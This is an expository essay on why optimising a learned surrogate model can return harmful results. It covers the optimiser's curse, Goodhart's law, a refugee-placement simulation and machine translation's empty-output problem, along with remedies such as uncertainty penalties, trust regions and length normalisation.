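# Why the global optimum of a learned model can be harmful, and whether uncertainty can tell an optimiser when to stop

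## The question and the terms it needs

Optimisation is the search for the best allowed option, as measured by some quantity. In many practical problems nobody has a formula for that quantity, or the formula takes too long to compute. People then fit a model to past data and search for the option with the best predicted value. Chemists look for new proteins and materials this way, and engineers look for better wings. But every model makes errors, so a search for the best predicted value finds options that the model overrates as well as good ones.

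*Constraint Learning to Define Trust Regions in Predictive-Model Embedded Optimization* (Shi, Emadikhiav and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from winemaking. A producer has laboratory measurements for many wines (pH, acidity, residual sugar and so on) and the score that critics gave each wine. The producer trains a neural network to predict the score from the measurements, then runs an optimiser to find the measurements with the highest predicted score. The score that critics would give the actual wine is the *true objective*, the real-world quantity the user wants to be high. The network is the *surrogate*, a model learned from data that the optimiser uses in place of the true objective. The *global optimum of the surrogate* is the allowed candidate with the best surrogate score. In this example, it combined high acidity with high pH. In the data, as in chemistry, high acidity goes with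 low pH, so the result was of no use to a winemaker.

An *exact search* ends with a proof that it has found the global optimum of the surrogate. *Constraint Learning by Optimizing over Trained Neural Networks* (Fang and Serra, 2026) explains how a solver can do this for a neural network. A common type of neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the larger of that sum and zero. Linear constraints and one yes-or-no variable per neuron can therefore describe a trained network of such neurons, and standard software can prove that no other design has a higher prediction. A *heuristic search* gives no such proof. One common heuristic (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025, *Offline Model-Based Optimization*) changes a design in small steps, each in the direction that raises the surrogate's prediction fastest, and returns the design it reaches after a set number of steps.

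### Why a good test result does not vouch for the optimum

The usual check on a surrogate is to hold back part of the data, predict it, and average the errors. That average measures error on inputs that resemble the training data, but an optimiser searches beyond them. *Mixed-Integer Optimization with Constraint Learning* (2021) notes that optimal solutions often lie at the extremes of what the constraints allow, and that predictions tend to get worse with distance from the data. For example, the wine data that *Wine Quality Prediction with Ensemble Trees* (Chen, 2025) calls canonical has 1,599 red wines with 11 measurements each. The box formed by the ranges of those measurements has 2,048 corners, where every measurement is at its minimum or maximum. Real wines are not found at these corners, and even one wine at each would leave 449 empty.

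A surrogate can be accurate on average and still choose the worst candidate. In an invented example, 10,000 candidates have true values spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the surrogate predicts all of them perfectly except the worst, which it scores at 1.01. Its R², the share of the variation in true values that the predictions account for, is about 0.999. A test on 500 random candidates would miss the error 95 times in 100, but an exact search would always find it and return the worst candidate. Ma and Zhao (2026) prove in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* that a surrogate can have an R² arbitrarily close to 1 and still rank the worst candidate first. A surrogate can also predict very badly and still choose the best candidate, for example if it overrates every candidate by the same large amount.

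Ma and Zhao also measured what happens in practice, which proofs of this kind do not establish. In one task the candidates were 576 settings of a classifier, and they had trained the classifier under every setting, so they knew all the true results. They fitted two linear surrogates by the same recipe. These overrated 24.7% and 25.2% of random candidates by more than a set tolerance, so they looked interchangeable. But when each surrogate was used to choose the highest-rated candidate from pools of 1,000 draws, one never overrated the chosen candidate beyond the tolerance and the other always did. Random forests (averages of many decision trees) were among the surrogates that overrated up to 33% of random candidates, yet their failures at the top pick died away as the pools grew. Search therefore does not always land on the errors, but the ordinary test on random candidates cannot be used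 to predict whether it will.

A worst-case bound would settle the matter. Write *f* for the true objective and *m* for the surrogate, and suppose that they differ by at most ε at every allowed candidate. Let *a* be the global optimum of *m* and *b* the global optimum of *f*. Then

f(a) ≥ m(a) − ε ≥ m(b) − ε ≥ f(b) − 2ε,

and exact search on the surrogate loses at most 2ε. Fang and Serra note that a large enough network can in theory come this close to most functions, but that the networks people use may be smaller and the training algorithms carry limited guarantees. An average over held-out data does not supply ε. Without it, part of any gain in surrogate score may come from the surrogate's errors and not from better true results, which is what *model exploitation* means in the chapters that follow. Kim and colleagues call it "objective hacking".

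### Lombardi and Milano's argument

*Boosting Combinatorial Problem Modeling with Machine Learning* (Lombardi and Milano, 2018) surveys the use of learned models in combinatorial optimisation, which deals with discrete choices such as schedules and assignments. The paper discusses minimising a cost, so lower values are better.

They point out that the solver prefers candidates with low predicted cost, and warn that a low prediction may reflect approximation error more than the quality of the solution. If the surrogate underestimates a candidate's cost, the solver picks that candidate, and anyone who can measure the result can retrain the surrogate to remove the error. If the surrogate overestimates the cost, the solver never picks the candidate, so the error is never corrected unless the solver also has information about the surrogate's accuracy. With a fixed collection of historical data,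 nobody can take new measurements, so both kinds of error remain.

Later, the same part of the survey discusses exact search and calls the practical value of global optima "questionable" when the model is only approximate. It adds that reaching one "may even be detrimental" if that solution has poor real-world robustness. It says information about the model's uncertainty should make it possible to stop the search earlier, depending on how accurate the model is. It reports no known attempt to do this, although a stopping rule based on disagreement between several models appeared in reinforcement learning the same year.

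They make two exceptions. The first is verifying a model's own properties, for instance by searching for the smallest change to an image that makes a classifier mislabel it. A proof of optimality is useful there because the network itself is under study, so there is no outside objective for it to misrepresent. The second exception, which they say holds to a lesser degree, covers problems where an accurate model exists but takes a lot of computation to run. The user can then run the accurate model on whatever the search returns.

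*Why and When Neural Networks Improve Local Approximation in Optimization* (Bian and Xie, 2026) measures the benefit of such a check. Its basic solver reached high accuracy on 67 of 117 test problems. That rose to 84 when a neural network suggested extra points and the solver kept only those that lowered the true function's value sufficiently. When the network's slope estimates replaced the solver's own, the count fell to 65. The benefit depended on the solver being weak, since a stronger one solved 88 problems alone and 86 with the same network. The compute-intensive model is also often a simulator, and Lombardi and Milano note elsewhere in the survey that a simulator can add an approximation of its own.

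The survey makes this argument in a few short passages and reports no experiment to support it. It also does not fully justify the step from "solvers favour errors" to "the global optimum may be detrimental", because an overrated candidate can still be the best one available. The next chapter uses the statistics of selection to distinguish the two outcomes. The survey's point about the neglect of uncertainty still held seven years later, when *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees* (2025) described uncertainty in predictions as "typically ignored" in work that puts learned constraints inside a solver.

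### Model uncertainty

*Model uncertainty* is a surrogate's estimate of how wrong it may be at a given input because it lacks data there. This is called *epistemic* uncertainty, and it differs from noise in the outcome, which is called *aleatoric* uncertainty. If two critics taste the same bottle and give it 6 and 7, that spread is noise, and scoring a thousand more bottles of the same wine would not remove it. If nobody has ever scored a wine with high acidity and high pH, the prediction for it has epistemic uncertainty, which scoring a few such bottles would greatly reduce. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) introduces both kinds. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) argues that what counts as reducible depends on what one defines as knowledge, so the boundary between the two can move. For example, a record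 of each critic's habits might let a model predict some of the noise. Epistemic uncertainty is the relevant kind for a search over a surrogate, because it is largest where data are scarcest.

Estimates of it come mostly from two kinds of model. A *Gaussian process* assumes that similar inputs have similar outputs, and returns a mean and a standard deviation for every input. The standard deviation is small next to the measured points and widens away from them. Kim and colleagues point to its price: the computation grows with the cube of the number of data points, so twice the data takes eight times the work. An *ensemble* is a set of several models trained for the same task, usually neural networks with different random starts or different samples of the data. If *M* models predict m₁(x), …, m_M(x) with average μ(x), their disagreement is the variance

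σ²(x) = (1/M) Σ (mᵢ(x) − μ(x))².

*Artificial Neural Networks as Surrogate Models in Black Box Optimization* (2026) computes this with five networks, but it chooses which candidates to evaluate by the average alone. The neglect of uncertainty that Lombardi and Milano noticed therefore persists even when the variance has been computed.

Models trained on the same data can share a mistake, so agreement within an ensemble is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks. Uncertainty estimates need *calibration*, meaning that the stated uncertainty matches the errors that occur. Like average error, calibration can be good on random candidates and poor on the ones an optimiser selects. Ma and Zhao tested a standard method that gives each prediction a lower bound, which the true value should fall below at most 20% of the time. The bound met this limit on random candidates, but on the candidates that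 the surrogate ranked first, the true value fell below it in up to 99% of cases.

### Stopping, penalising and constraining

Suppose that a usable estimate of uncertainty exists. A *stopping rule* ends the search before it reaches the surrogate's optimum or the end of the planned budget. Lombardi and Milano had such a rule in mind. As an exact solver runs, it calculates how much better any remaining candidate could be by the surrogate's score. If that gap is down to a tenth of a point and the surrogate is commonly wrong by half a point, further search is hardly worth the time. But stopping for this reason only saves time. Stopping prevents harm only if later candidates are worse in reality than earlier ones and the uncertainty estimate shows when they start to get worse.

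Bayesian optimisation, which takes a real measurement at each step, already has stopping rules, but they decide when further measurements are no longer worthwhile. These rules also depend on the model. *Stopping Bayesian Optimization with Probabilistic Regret Bounds* (2024) reports that on one test function 33% of runs overestimated the function's smoothness and settled in a local minimum. Ma and Zhao argue for a stricter rule, under which a surrogate may guide what to try next but the decision to stop should rest on true evaluations, because otherwise the model's confidence has no independent evidence to support it. They leave room for uncertainty estimates calibrated against true results.

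An *uncertainty penalty* changes the score without stopping the search. The optimiser maximises m(x) − λσ(x), where σ is the uncertainty and λ sets the size of the deduction. With λ = 1, a wine with a predicted score of 8.5 and an uncertainty of 1.5 loses to one with 7.8 and 0.3. The same formula with a plus sign, which rewards uncertainty, is just as common. Lombardi and Milano, for example, suggest that a solver could focus on the lower end of a confidence interval. They are minimising, so the lower end is the optimistic one and favours uncertain candidates. Kim and colleagues explain that an optimiser that can still take measurements seeks uncertain candidates in order to learn from them, while one with a fixed data set and a single final choice does better to avoid them.

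A *trust region* is a constraint that keeps candidates close to the data on which the surrogate was trained. In classical nonlinear optimisation, the term means a region around the current point of the search. *Mixed-Integer Optimization with Constraint Learning* restricts candidates to the convex hull of the data, which is the set of weighted averages of observed inputs. It also shows how an ensemble can act as a constraint, by allowing a candidate only if no more than a chosen share of the models predict that it breaks a limit.

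Shi and colleagues compared several trust regions on 210 problems with known answers. On average, the best region closed 73% of the gap between the true value of the unconstrained solution and the true optimum, and the convex hull closed 44%. They centred the training data on the true optimum, which favours any rule that stays near the data. When the best designs lie outside the data, a trust region excludes them along with the errors. For one of the regions, they also tried a penalty instead of a constraint and got very similar results, so the choice between penalty and constraint can matter less than the measure of distance.

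The usual measure of how far a tuned language model has moved from its starting model is the *KL divergence*. It is the average, over answers that the tuned model produces, of the logarithm of the ratio of the tuned model's probability for the answer to the starting model's. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as the tuned model favours answers that the starting model would rarely have produced.

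## The optimiser's curse, and when it turns from disappointment into harm

Someone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect it to turn out worse than its estimate, even if every estimate is right on average. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They wrote about analysts who rank business decisions by estimated value, but the argument applies to any search over uncertain scores.

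The proof takes one line. As before, *f* is the true objective, *m* is the surrogate, *a* is the candidate with the highest estimate and *b* is the candidate that is truly best. Suppose that *m* is *unbiased*, meaning that its error at each candidate would average zero over all the data sets that someone might have collected. The disappointment is m(a) − f(a), and

m(a) − f(a) ≥ m(a) − f(b) ≥ m(b) − f(b).

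The first step holds because no candidate has a higher true value than *b*, and the second because no candidate has a higher estimate than *a*. The choice of *b* does not depend on the estimates, so the right-hand side averages zero. The average disappointment is therefore at least zero, and it is positive if errors ever lift another candidate's estimate above *b*'s. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives the proof in this form, which assumes nothing about the shape of the error distribution.

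Smith and Winkler's simplest example has three options, all truly worth 0. The estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate averages 0, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option will be disappointed by 0.85 on average. The disappointment is proportional to the standard deviation, so doubling that would raise it to 1.7. It also grows with the number of options, though more and more slowly, from 0.56 for two options to 1.54 for ten and about 3.2 for a thousand.

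The average disappointment is largest when the options have equal value. If the three options are truly worth −1, 0 and 1, it falls to 0.54, and the best option has the highest estimate 73% of the time. The article gave 0.22 because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected. Shared errors also reduce the disappointment. If an oil company compares several ways to develop one field, every estimate may depend on the same guess about how much oil is there. A wrong guess raises or lowers all the estimates together, so it has less effect on which one is highest.

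### When more search still helps

The proof does not show that picking the highest estimate is a mistake. In the three-option example every choice is worth 0, so picking the highest estimate loses nothing. Suppose instead that the true values have a mean of 0 and that both they and the errors have a standard deviation of 1. Half of the variance in the estimates then comes from real differences, and on average half of any candidate's lead is real. With ten candidates, the one with the highest estimate has an average estimate of 2.2 and an average true value of 1.1. With a thousand, the figures are 4.6 and 2.3. The larger search roughly doubles both the disappointment and the true value, so stopping at ten candidates to limit the disappointment would give up about half of the true value.

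The general rule needs a *prior*, which is an assumption about how the true values are distributed before anyone sees an estimate. Let the prior be normal with mean μ and variance s², and let the errors be normal with variance τ². Candidates with an estimate of *v* then have an average true value of

μ + k(v − μ), where k = s²/(s² + τ²).

This average is the *posterior mean*, and statisticians call the pull towards μ *shrinkage*. If every candidate has the same μ, s and τ, the formula lowers the high estimates without changing their order, so the candidate with the highest estimate is still the best choice and exact search is the right way to find it. Search can do harm only if the errors have a distribution with a different shape, differ in size between candidates, or don't average out.

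### Long-tailed errors

*When More Selection is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) simulated 50 firms, each with a skill of 0 or 1 and a performance equal to skill plus luck. Each firm drew its luck once and kept it. In every period, new firms replaced the worst-performing tenth. The simulations differed only in the shape of the distribution of luck. The share of skilled firms kept rising when luck was normally distributed. When luck came from a distribution with far more extreme values (Student's t with one degree of freedom), the share rose at first, then fell almost to its starting level of one half. In this second case, firms that had survived 100 periods were less likely to be skilled than firms that had survived 20.

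Under the long-tailed distribution, about 67% of firms with a performance above 1 are skilled, but only 53% of those above 10, because a skilled firm needs luck above 9 to pass 10, an unskilled firm needs luck above 10, and the two are almost equally likely. Under the normal distribution, the share of skilled firms rises from 76% of those above 1 to 94% of those above 3. Denrell and colleagues prove that, as the threshold rises, the share falls back to the share among all firms exactly when luck is *long-tailed*, which means that a value known to exceed a very high threshold will probably exceed it by any fixed amount. Choosing only firms with extreme performance is then worse than choosing those with moderately high performance, though no worse than choosing at random.

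When firms drew new luck in every period, selection increased the share of skilled firms whatever the distribution. A fixed surrogate is like the firms that keep their luck, because it makes the same error about a candidate every time the optimiser queries it, while each real measurement has a new error.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study a measure that equals the true goal plus an independent error. In one case between the two above, where the goal has an upper limit and the errors follow an exponential distribution, stricter selection raises the true value up to a point and then has no further effect. For power-law errors, whose tails are very long, they suggest a limit on how selective to be. If the correlation between measure and goal is ρ, one should not select a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1). A correlation of 0.99 justifies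 taking the top 14% and no less, and taking the top 1% requires 0.99995. With normal errors this limit would be far too cautious, so a user has to know how long the tail is, which the average error does not reveal. (Long tails come up again with reward models for language models.)

El-Mhamdi and Hoang's worst case allows the error to depend on the goal. If the worst candidates have the longest-tailed errors, strict selection favours those candidates, and the expected true value can fall without limit.

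### Unequal errors

A milder version of that worst case can occur even when the surrogate's errors are normally distributed. An example with invented numbers has two types of candidate. Type A candidates resemble the training data, and their true values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The surrogate's errors on them have a standard deviation of 0.5. Type B candidates lie far from the data, and their true values have a mean of −6 and the same standard deviation as type A's, but the surrogate's errors on them have a standard deviation of 3. The table gives averages over many repetitions of the search.

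| Candidates of each type | Top A: score (true value) | Top B: score (true value) | Highest score is a B | True value of the highest-scoring candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.7 (1.4) | −1.1 (−5.5) | 8% | 0.9 |
| 100 | 2.8 (2.2) | 1.9 (−5.2) | 25% | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.6 (2.9) | 4.2 (−5.0) | 69% | −2.4 |

The surrogate is unbiased for both types, and a typical B scores 6 points below a typical A. But the scores of type B have a standard deviation of 3.2, against 1.1 for type A, so a larger search raises the top B almost three times as fast as the top A. With 1,000 of each, the search usually returns a B that is worth about −5. This is harm in the full sense, since a random A would have been worth 0. The average result is already lower with 100 of each than with 10, although the top A still outscores the top B on average, because even an occasional B is so costly. (For language models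 that sample many answers and keep the best, there is a formula for where such a crossover occurs.)

The same thing can happen with people. *A normative theory of luck* describes a model from *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability* (Denrell and Liu, 2012). In this model, exceptional success tends to occur where early success makes later success more likely. Early luck can then outweigh merit, so the most successful people can have less merit than those who did moderately well.

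### The Bayesian correction

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to rank the options by posterior mean. For type A, k is 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8, so the top score of 3.6 shrinks to 2.9. For type B, k is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1, so the top score of 4.2 becomes −6 + 0.1 × 10.2, or about −5. The corrected ranking picks the type A candidate. It also removes the disappointment, because the average true value of such a candidate is 2.9. Under this ranking, the average true value of the choice rises from 1.4 to 2.2 to 2.9 as the search grows, so there is no reason to stop early. An uncertainty penalty makes the same choice between the two top candidates if it deducts more than about a quarter of the error's standard deviation from each score.

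Both methods need information that the scores alone do not supply. Ben-Haim asks where the Bayesian method's probability distributions are supposed to come from. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post about Smith and Winkler's article, describes their analysis as hierarchical, meaning that they estimate the prior from the whole set of options. In the example, we could estimate from a thousand scores of type B that their mean is close to −6 and their variance is about 10. But we would have to compare scores with true results to learn that nine-tenths of that variance is error.

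Some mistakes in the prior matter more than others. With 1,000 candidates of each type:

- An analyst who knows the size of the errors but wrongly assumes a mean of 0 for both types gives the top B a posterior mean of 0.4. The top A has 2.9, so the choice is still right.
- An analyst who knows the means but assumes that type B has errors as small as type A's gives the top B 2.2. The A still wins, but with 10,000 of each type the B would win by 3.7 to 3.4.
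- An analyst who makes both mistakes applies the same correction to every candidate. The order stays as it was, and the B wins by 3.4 to 2.9.

In this example, the wrong mean does no damage by itself, and underestimating the errors only delays the bad choice until the search is larger.

Ben-Haim considers a method that needs no prior. The user sets a required value and calculates how far off each option's estimate could be, in units of that option's error, before the result fell below the requirement. If the requirement is 0, the top A has a margin of 3.6/0.5, or about 7, and the top B has a margin of 4.2/3, or 1.4, so the user would choose the A. If the requirement is above about 3.5, the top B has the larger margin, so a user with an ambitious target would still make the bad choice. This method also depends on the size of each option's error.

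### What is left for a stopping rule

Stopping becomes useful when that size is unknown. Suppose the user knows how both types behave in general, for example from past trials, but cannot tell whether a given candidate is an A or a B. A candidate with a score of 2.5 is an A nine times in ten and has an average true value of 1.3. At a score of 3.6 the average is slightly below 0, and at 4.2 it is −2.4. The average is highest near a score of 2.5, so the best choice is a candidate with about that score, even if others score higher.

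A search that improves a candidate in small steps could make this choice by stopping at a score of 2.5. A search that draws candidates at random and accepts the first one above a threshold gets a slightly lower true value, about 1.0 with the best threshold, because some accepted candidates score far above it. Both results are much better than the −2.4 from taking the top score among 1,000 candidates of each type, but much worse than the 2.9 from the Bayesian ranking when the types are known. Lombardi and Milano's idea of stopping early is therefore useful when we don't know which candidates the surrogate is likely to misjudge. The threshold has to be set using true results at high scores, because the surrogate's scores keep rising past 2.5, where the true values begin to fall.

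### Errors that do not average out

So far the errors at each candidate have averaged zero, but many surrogates also have systematic errors, which more data of the same kind would not remove. Discussions of *Goodhart's law*, usually quoted as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", make the same distinction. Manheim and Garrabrant divided the law into four forms, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains the two that matter here. The *regressional* form, which includes the two-type example, arises whenever a measure and a goal are imperfectly correlated, as when a basketball team picks players by height alone. The essay describes it as the easiest to overcome, by using Bayesian methods. In the *extremal* form, optimisation moves outside the range where the correlation held, and the change is harder to anticipate. The other two forms, which *The Problem with Metrics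 is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) also defines, concern a measure that does not cause the goal and people who game the measure.

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives a simple example of systematic error. A treatment can have any strength from 0 to 1. The outcome rises linearly up to some strength near the maximum, then drops sharply to 0. The analyst has unlimited data without noise, and fits a straight line through the origin. If the drop begins at a strength of 0.99 and the best outcome is 1, the line has a mean squared error of only about 0.003. Its highest prediction is 0.995, at full strength, where the real outcome is 0.

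With unlimited data, every new sample gives the same straight line. An ensemble of such lines would agree perfectly at the harmful optimum, so a stopping rule or penalty based on disagreement would have no effect. Bayesian shrinkage would not help either if it treated the straight line as correct. Fixing this would require a better model or a trial at full strength.

Their second case shows that even a model of the right form can have this problem. Suppose that language skills help refugees find work equally in two cities, but almost all past refugees went to the second city. It is then impossible to tell from the data whether the skills help everywhere or only there. Ridge regression, which fits a linear model while keeping its coefficients small, divides the effect evenly between the two explanations. This hardly affects predictions for refugees like those in the data, but it makes the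 model predict that skills help more in the second city. An optimiser therefore sends the more skilled people there and the less skilled to the first city, and predicts a gain that does not exist. Retraining on new data of the same kind reproduces the error.

### Promised and real gains in refugee matching

Bastani and colleagues searched ten years of the journal *Management Science* to find out how often researchers rely on such predictions. They started with 875 papers that matched their keywords, used a language model to narrow these to 111, and read those in full. In 55 of them, the researchers had estimated a model from data, used it to optimise a decision, and reported an improvement. In 53 of the 55, they had calculated the improvement from a model's predictions, and in 35 of those from the same model they had optimised. Only nine gave a confidence interval for the gain, and none of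 these intervals allowed for the effect of optimisation. The search selected papers that reported a gain in their abstracts, so these figures show how researchers who claim such gains usually support them, not what is typical of the whole journal.

The same paper includes a simulation of refugee placement in the United States. Two earlier studies, by Bansak and colleagues (2018) and Ahani and colleagues (2021), had trained models to predict where each refugee would be likely to find work, used the predictions to optimise placements, and reported employment gains of 22% to 75%. Bastani and colleagues built an artificial population with similar characteristics and 43 locations. Each person's chance of finding work was the average of a personal score and a location score. The two scores did not interact and every location was full, so moving people around could not change expected employment,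 and the true gain from optimisation was zero by design.

They trained models on 33,000 simulated refugees, optimised the placement of 1,000 more, and repeated this 250 times. Boosted decision trees, the kind of model Bansak's team had used, predicted a gain of around 60%, which was false. Two other kinds of model predicted smaller gains, which were also false, but did worse than the boosted trees under other settings. The optimised placements did not reduce employment, so this was disappointment rather than harm. An agency that believed the prediction could still have wasted money on the new system or passed over a better one.

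Bastani and colleagues also retrained each kind of model on 250 resampled versions of the training data, as Ahani's team had done, and used the resulting ensemble to evaluate the placements. The false gain shrank but remained large for the boosted trees, and it grew for a regularised regression. A third method, honest random forests, lost most of its bias in this simulation but still had large errors in other simulations.

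Inverse probability weighting provides an unbiased check. It uses only the people who had already been randomly assigned to the location the new policy would choose for them, and gives more weight to the rarer placements. With 43 locations, few people qualify, and in the simulation the estimates varied too much to confirm or refute a gain. Bastani and colleagues consider this middle range of data size the most dangerous, because there is enough data to train a model that looks accurate but too little to check what the optimiser does with it.

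The simulation shows that the usual way of evaluating placement systems would produce a large estimated gain whether or not there was any gain. Bastani and colleagues stress that this does not prove the real systems ineffective. Bansak's team has since begun developing estimates that do not rely on the model, and Bastani and colleagues describe the preliminary results as promising.

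## Machine translation, where exact search returned empty sentences

A neural translation system learns from pairs of sentences, each an original and a human translation. It builds its output from *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given the original *x* and the tokens so far, the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next, including a marker that ends the sentence. The probability of a whole translation is the product

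P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(end | x, y₁, …, yₙ).

Machine translation systems usually search for an output with a high probability, which serves as a surrogate for the true objective, translation quality. Training makes the human translations in the data as probable as possible, but it doesn't teach the network to predict quality. Anyone who searches for the most probable output therefore assumes that it will also be a good translation.

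Nobody can check every possible translation, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more translations of up to 20 tokens than there are atoms in the observable universe (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019, *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*). The standard heuristic is *beam search*, which keeps a fixed number of partial translations, called the *beam width*. With a beam width of ten, it extends all ten with every possible token at each step and keeps the ten most probable results. It stops when the most probable one is complete. A beam width of 1 is called *greedy search*. Beam search can miss the global optimum because it may discard the opening of the most probable sentence early on.

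Widening the beam beyond a certain point makes translations worse, even though a more thorough search should improve them. Translation researchers call this the "beam search curse". The usual measure of quality is BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on the words and short phrases an output shares with a human translation, with a penalty for outputs that are too short. In an English–German test in the survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), BLEU peaked at a beam width of 10, and wider beams produced outputs that were too short.

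### What exact search returned

Stahlberg and Byrne wrote an exact search to find out where this trend ended. It starts with the translation that beam search found, then explores the alternatives one branch at a time. Each added token multiplies the probability by a number below 1, so a partial translation can only become less probable as it grows. The search can therefore drop a branch once its probability falls below that of the best complete translation so far. When no branches are left, the best translation found is proven to be the global optimum. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) proves that this problem is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case quickly. But the search finished for all 2,169 sentences of an English–German news test set.

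| Search | BLEU | Missed the global optimum | Empty outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam width 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For just over half of the sentences, the most probable translation was the end marker alone. This was true of almost all source sentences longer than 40 tokens. BLEU only roughly tracks human judgement, but an empty translation is useless by any standard, so exact search did harm. Beam search missed the global optimum for 53.6% of sentences even with a beam width of 100. Stahlberg and Byrne also tested three networks of other designs. The global optimum was empty for between 41% and 48% of sentences with two of them, and for 25.8% with the largest, which also translated best.

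### Why short outputs win

Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the network gives the end marker a probability of 0.0005 as the first token, and gives each token of a good translation a probability of 0.65. A good translation of 10 tokens has a probability of 0.65¹⁰, or about 0.013, far above the empty output's 0.0005. At 20 tokens, the probability falls to 0.65²⁰, or about 0.00018, and the empty output is almost three times as probable. The empty output is more probable than any good translation of 18 or more tokens.

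Beam search with a width of 10 avoids the empty output by accident. If at least ten other first tokens have a probability above 0.0005, the empty output drops out at the first step. In a beam of several hundred, it might stay in and end up ranked above the other candidates, whose probabilities fall as they get longer.

Two of Stahlberg and Byrne's experiments confirm that this error is systematic rather than random. When they required outputs to be longer than a quarter of the source sentence, many of the new global optima were still far too short. They then fixed the output length in advance, using the 48% of test sentences for which this slower search was practical. Exact search got the same BLEU as beam search, 37.0, when restricted to the length of the beam search output, and 37.9 when restricted to the length of the human translation. Exact search did no harm among outputs of equal length,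 so the damage came from comparing outputs of different lengths.

### Is the model at fault, or the search for the most probable output?

One explanation is that the problem comes from training. *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs* (2020) examines label smoothing, a common technique that trains the network to leave some probability for tokens other than the correct one. This mainly lowers the probability of translations of normal length, because the reduction applies at every token. For example, reducing each token's probability by a tenth reduces the probability of a 20-token translation by 88%. Smoothing also raises the probability of the empty output, because the same end marker is used for sentences of every length. If this explanation is right, better training should reduce the problem.

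Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, instead blame searching for the most probable output. They drew 1,000 random outputs per sentence from models for English paired with German, Nepali and Sinhala. On German and English news, the 1,000 outputs covered less than a tenth of the total probability on average, so any single output has a tiny share. Empty outputs, when they appeared at all, appeared about once per 1,000. The random outputs matched human translations fairly well in length and word choice, while beam search outputs were usually shorter. Eikema and Aziz conclude that the model can describe human translation well as a whole even if its most probable output is almost arbitrary.

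*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a simple random process to illustrate the difference between the most probable sequence and a typical one. If A has a probability of 0.8 at every step and B has 0.2, the most probable sequence is all A's, but a long random sequence is almost never all A's.

Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, go further and show that even a perfectly trained model can have a bad global optimum. Suppose a scientific paper has 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts, but one training example in a trillion is one of ten bad texts. Each bad text is then far more probable than any single good abstract, even though only one random output in a trillion would be bad. Their measurements on a Chinese–English model fit this account. The probability of an empty output fell as the source sentences grew longer, but not fast enough to make up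 for the remaining probability being split among more good translations.

These explanations are compatible. Label smoothing can worsen a problem that would exist without it, and the large difference between networks suggests that the model matters too.

Meister, Vieira and Cotterell (2020), in *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?*, ask why beam search works so well. They define the *surprisal* of a token as the negative logarithm of its probability. Beam search discards very surprising tokens, which tends to spread surprisal evenly over the sentence. Cognitive scientists have hypothesised that speakers prefer such sentences. To test the idea, Meister et al. subtracted a penalty for uneven or high surprisal from the log-probability. On an English–French test, ordinary beam search fell from a BLEU of 36.4 at width 5 to 14.7 at width 500. With the best penalties, it still scored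 36.35 at width 500. Exact search with a strong enough penalty also came close to ordinary beam search.

The penalty may work partly because it rules out empty outputs. In the invented example, the squared surprisals add up to about 4 for the 20-token translation and 58 for the empty one. But Meister and colleagues got better results with the penalty than with a correction for length alone, which suggests that evenness itself helps.

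### Remedies

*Length normalisation* corrects for length by dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens. In the example, the empty output then scores −7.6 and the 20-token translation −0.43, so the translation ranks first. On Stahlberg and Byrne's reduced test set, length normalisation raised the BLEU of exact search from 27.2 to 36.4. Beam search with a width of 10 and no correction got 37.0, so exact search no longer did serious harm but still brought no benefit. Length normalisation also doesn't correct bad outputs of normal length. Yoshida and colleagues give the example of a model that copies the original sentence instead of translating it.

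*Minimum Bayes risk decoding* draws a set of random outputs from the model, measures how similar each one is to the others, and returns the one with the highest average similarity instead of searching for the most probable output. An empty output resembles almost nothing else in the set, so it scores badly even if it is the most probable output. *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2025) notes that choosing the most probable output is a special case, in which similarity is 1 for identical outputs and 0 for all others.

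Eikema and Aziz tried this with 30 outputs per sentence and scored the results with METEOR, another measure of overlap with a human translation. The method scored higher than beam search on Nepali and Sinhala, which have little training data, averaging 26.0 against 24.3. It scored lower on German, averaging 34.4 against 37.1. The best amount of search can also depend on the quality measure. In *Quality-Aware Self-Correcting Speech Translation on an Edge Device* (2026), a similar method got its best BLEU score with 10 candidates, but its best score on COMET, a neural measure of translation quality, came with 3.

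Wu, Lei and Monz (2025), in *Calibrating Translation Decoding with Quality Estimation on LLMs*, corrected the surrogate itself. They sampled several translations of each training sentence, rated them with an automatic quality model, and trained the translation model so that its probabilities rose and fell with the ratings. Before this training, beam search with a width of 5 did worse than sampling ten outputs and keeping the one a separate scorer rated highest. Afterwards, it did about as well as keeping the best of 100. Human judges who rated 200 translations into Chinese preferred the retrained model's version 106 times and the original's 32 times.

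### Newer language models

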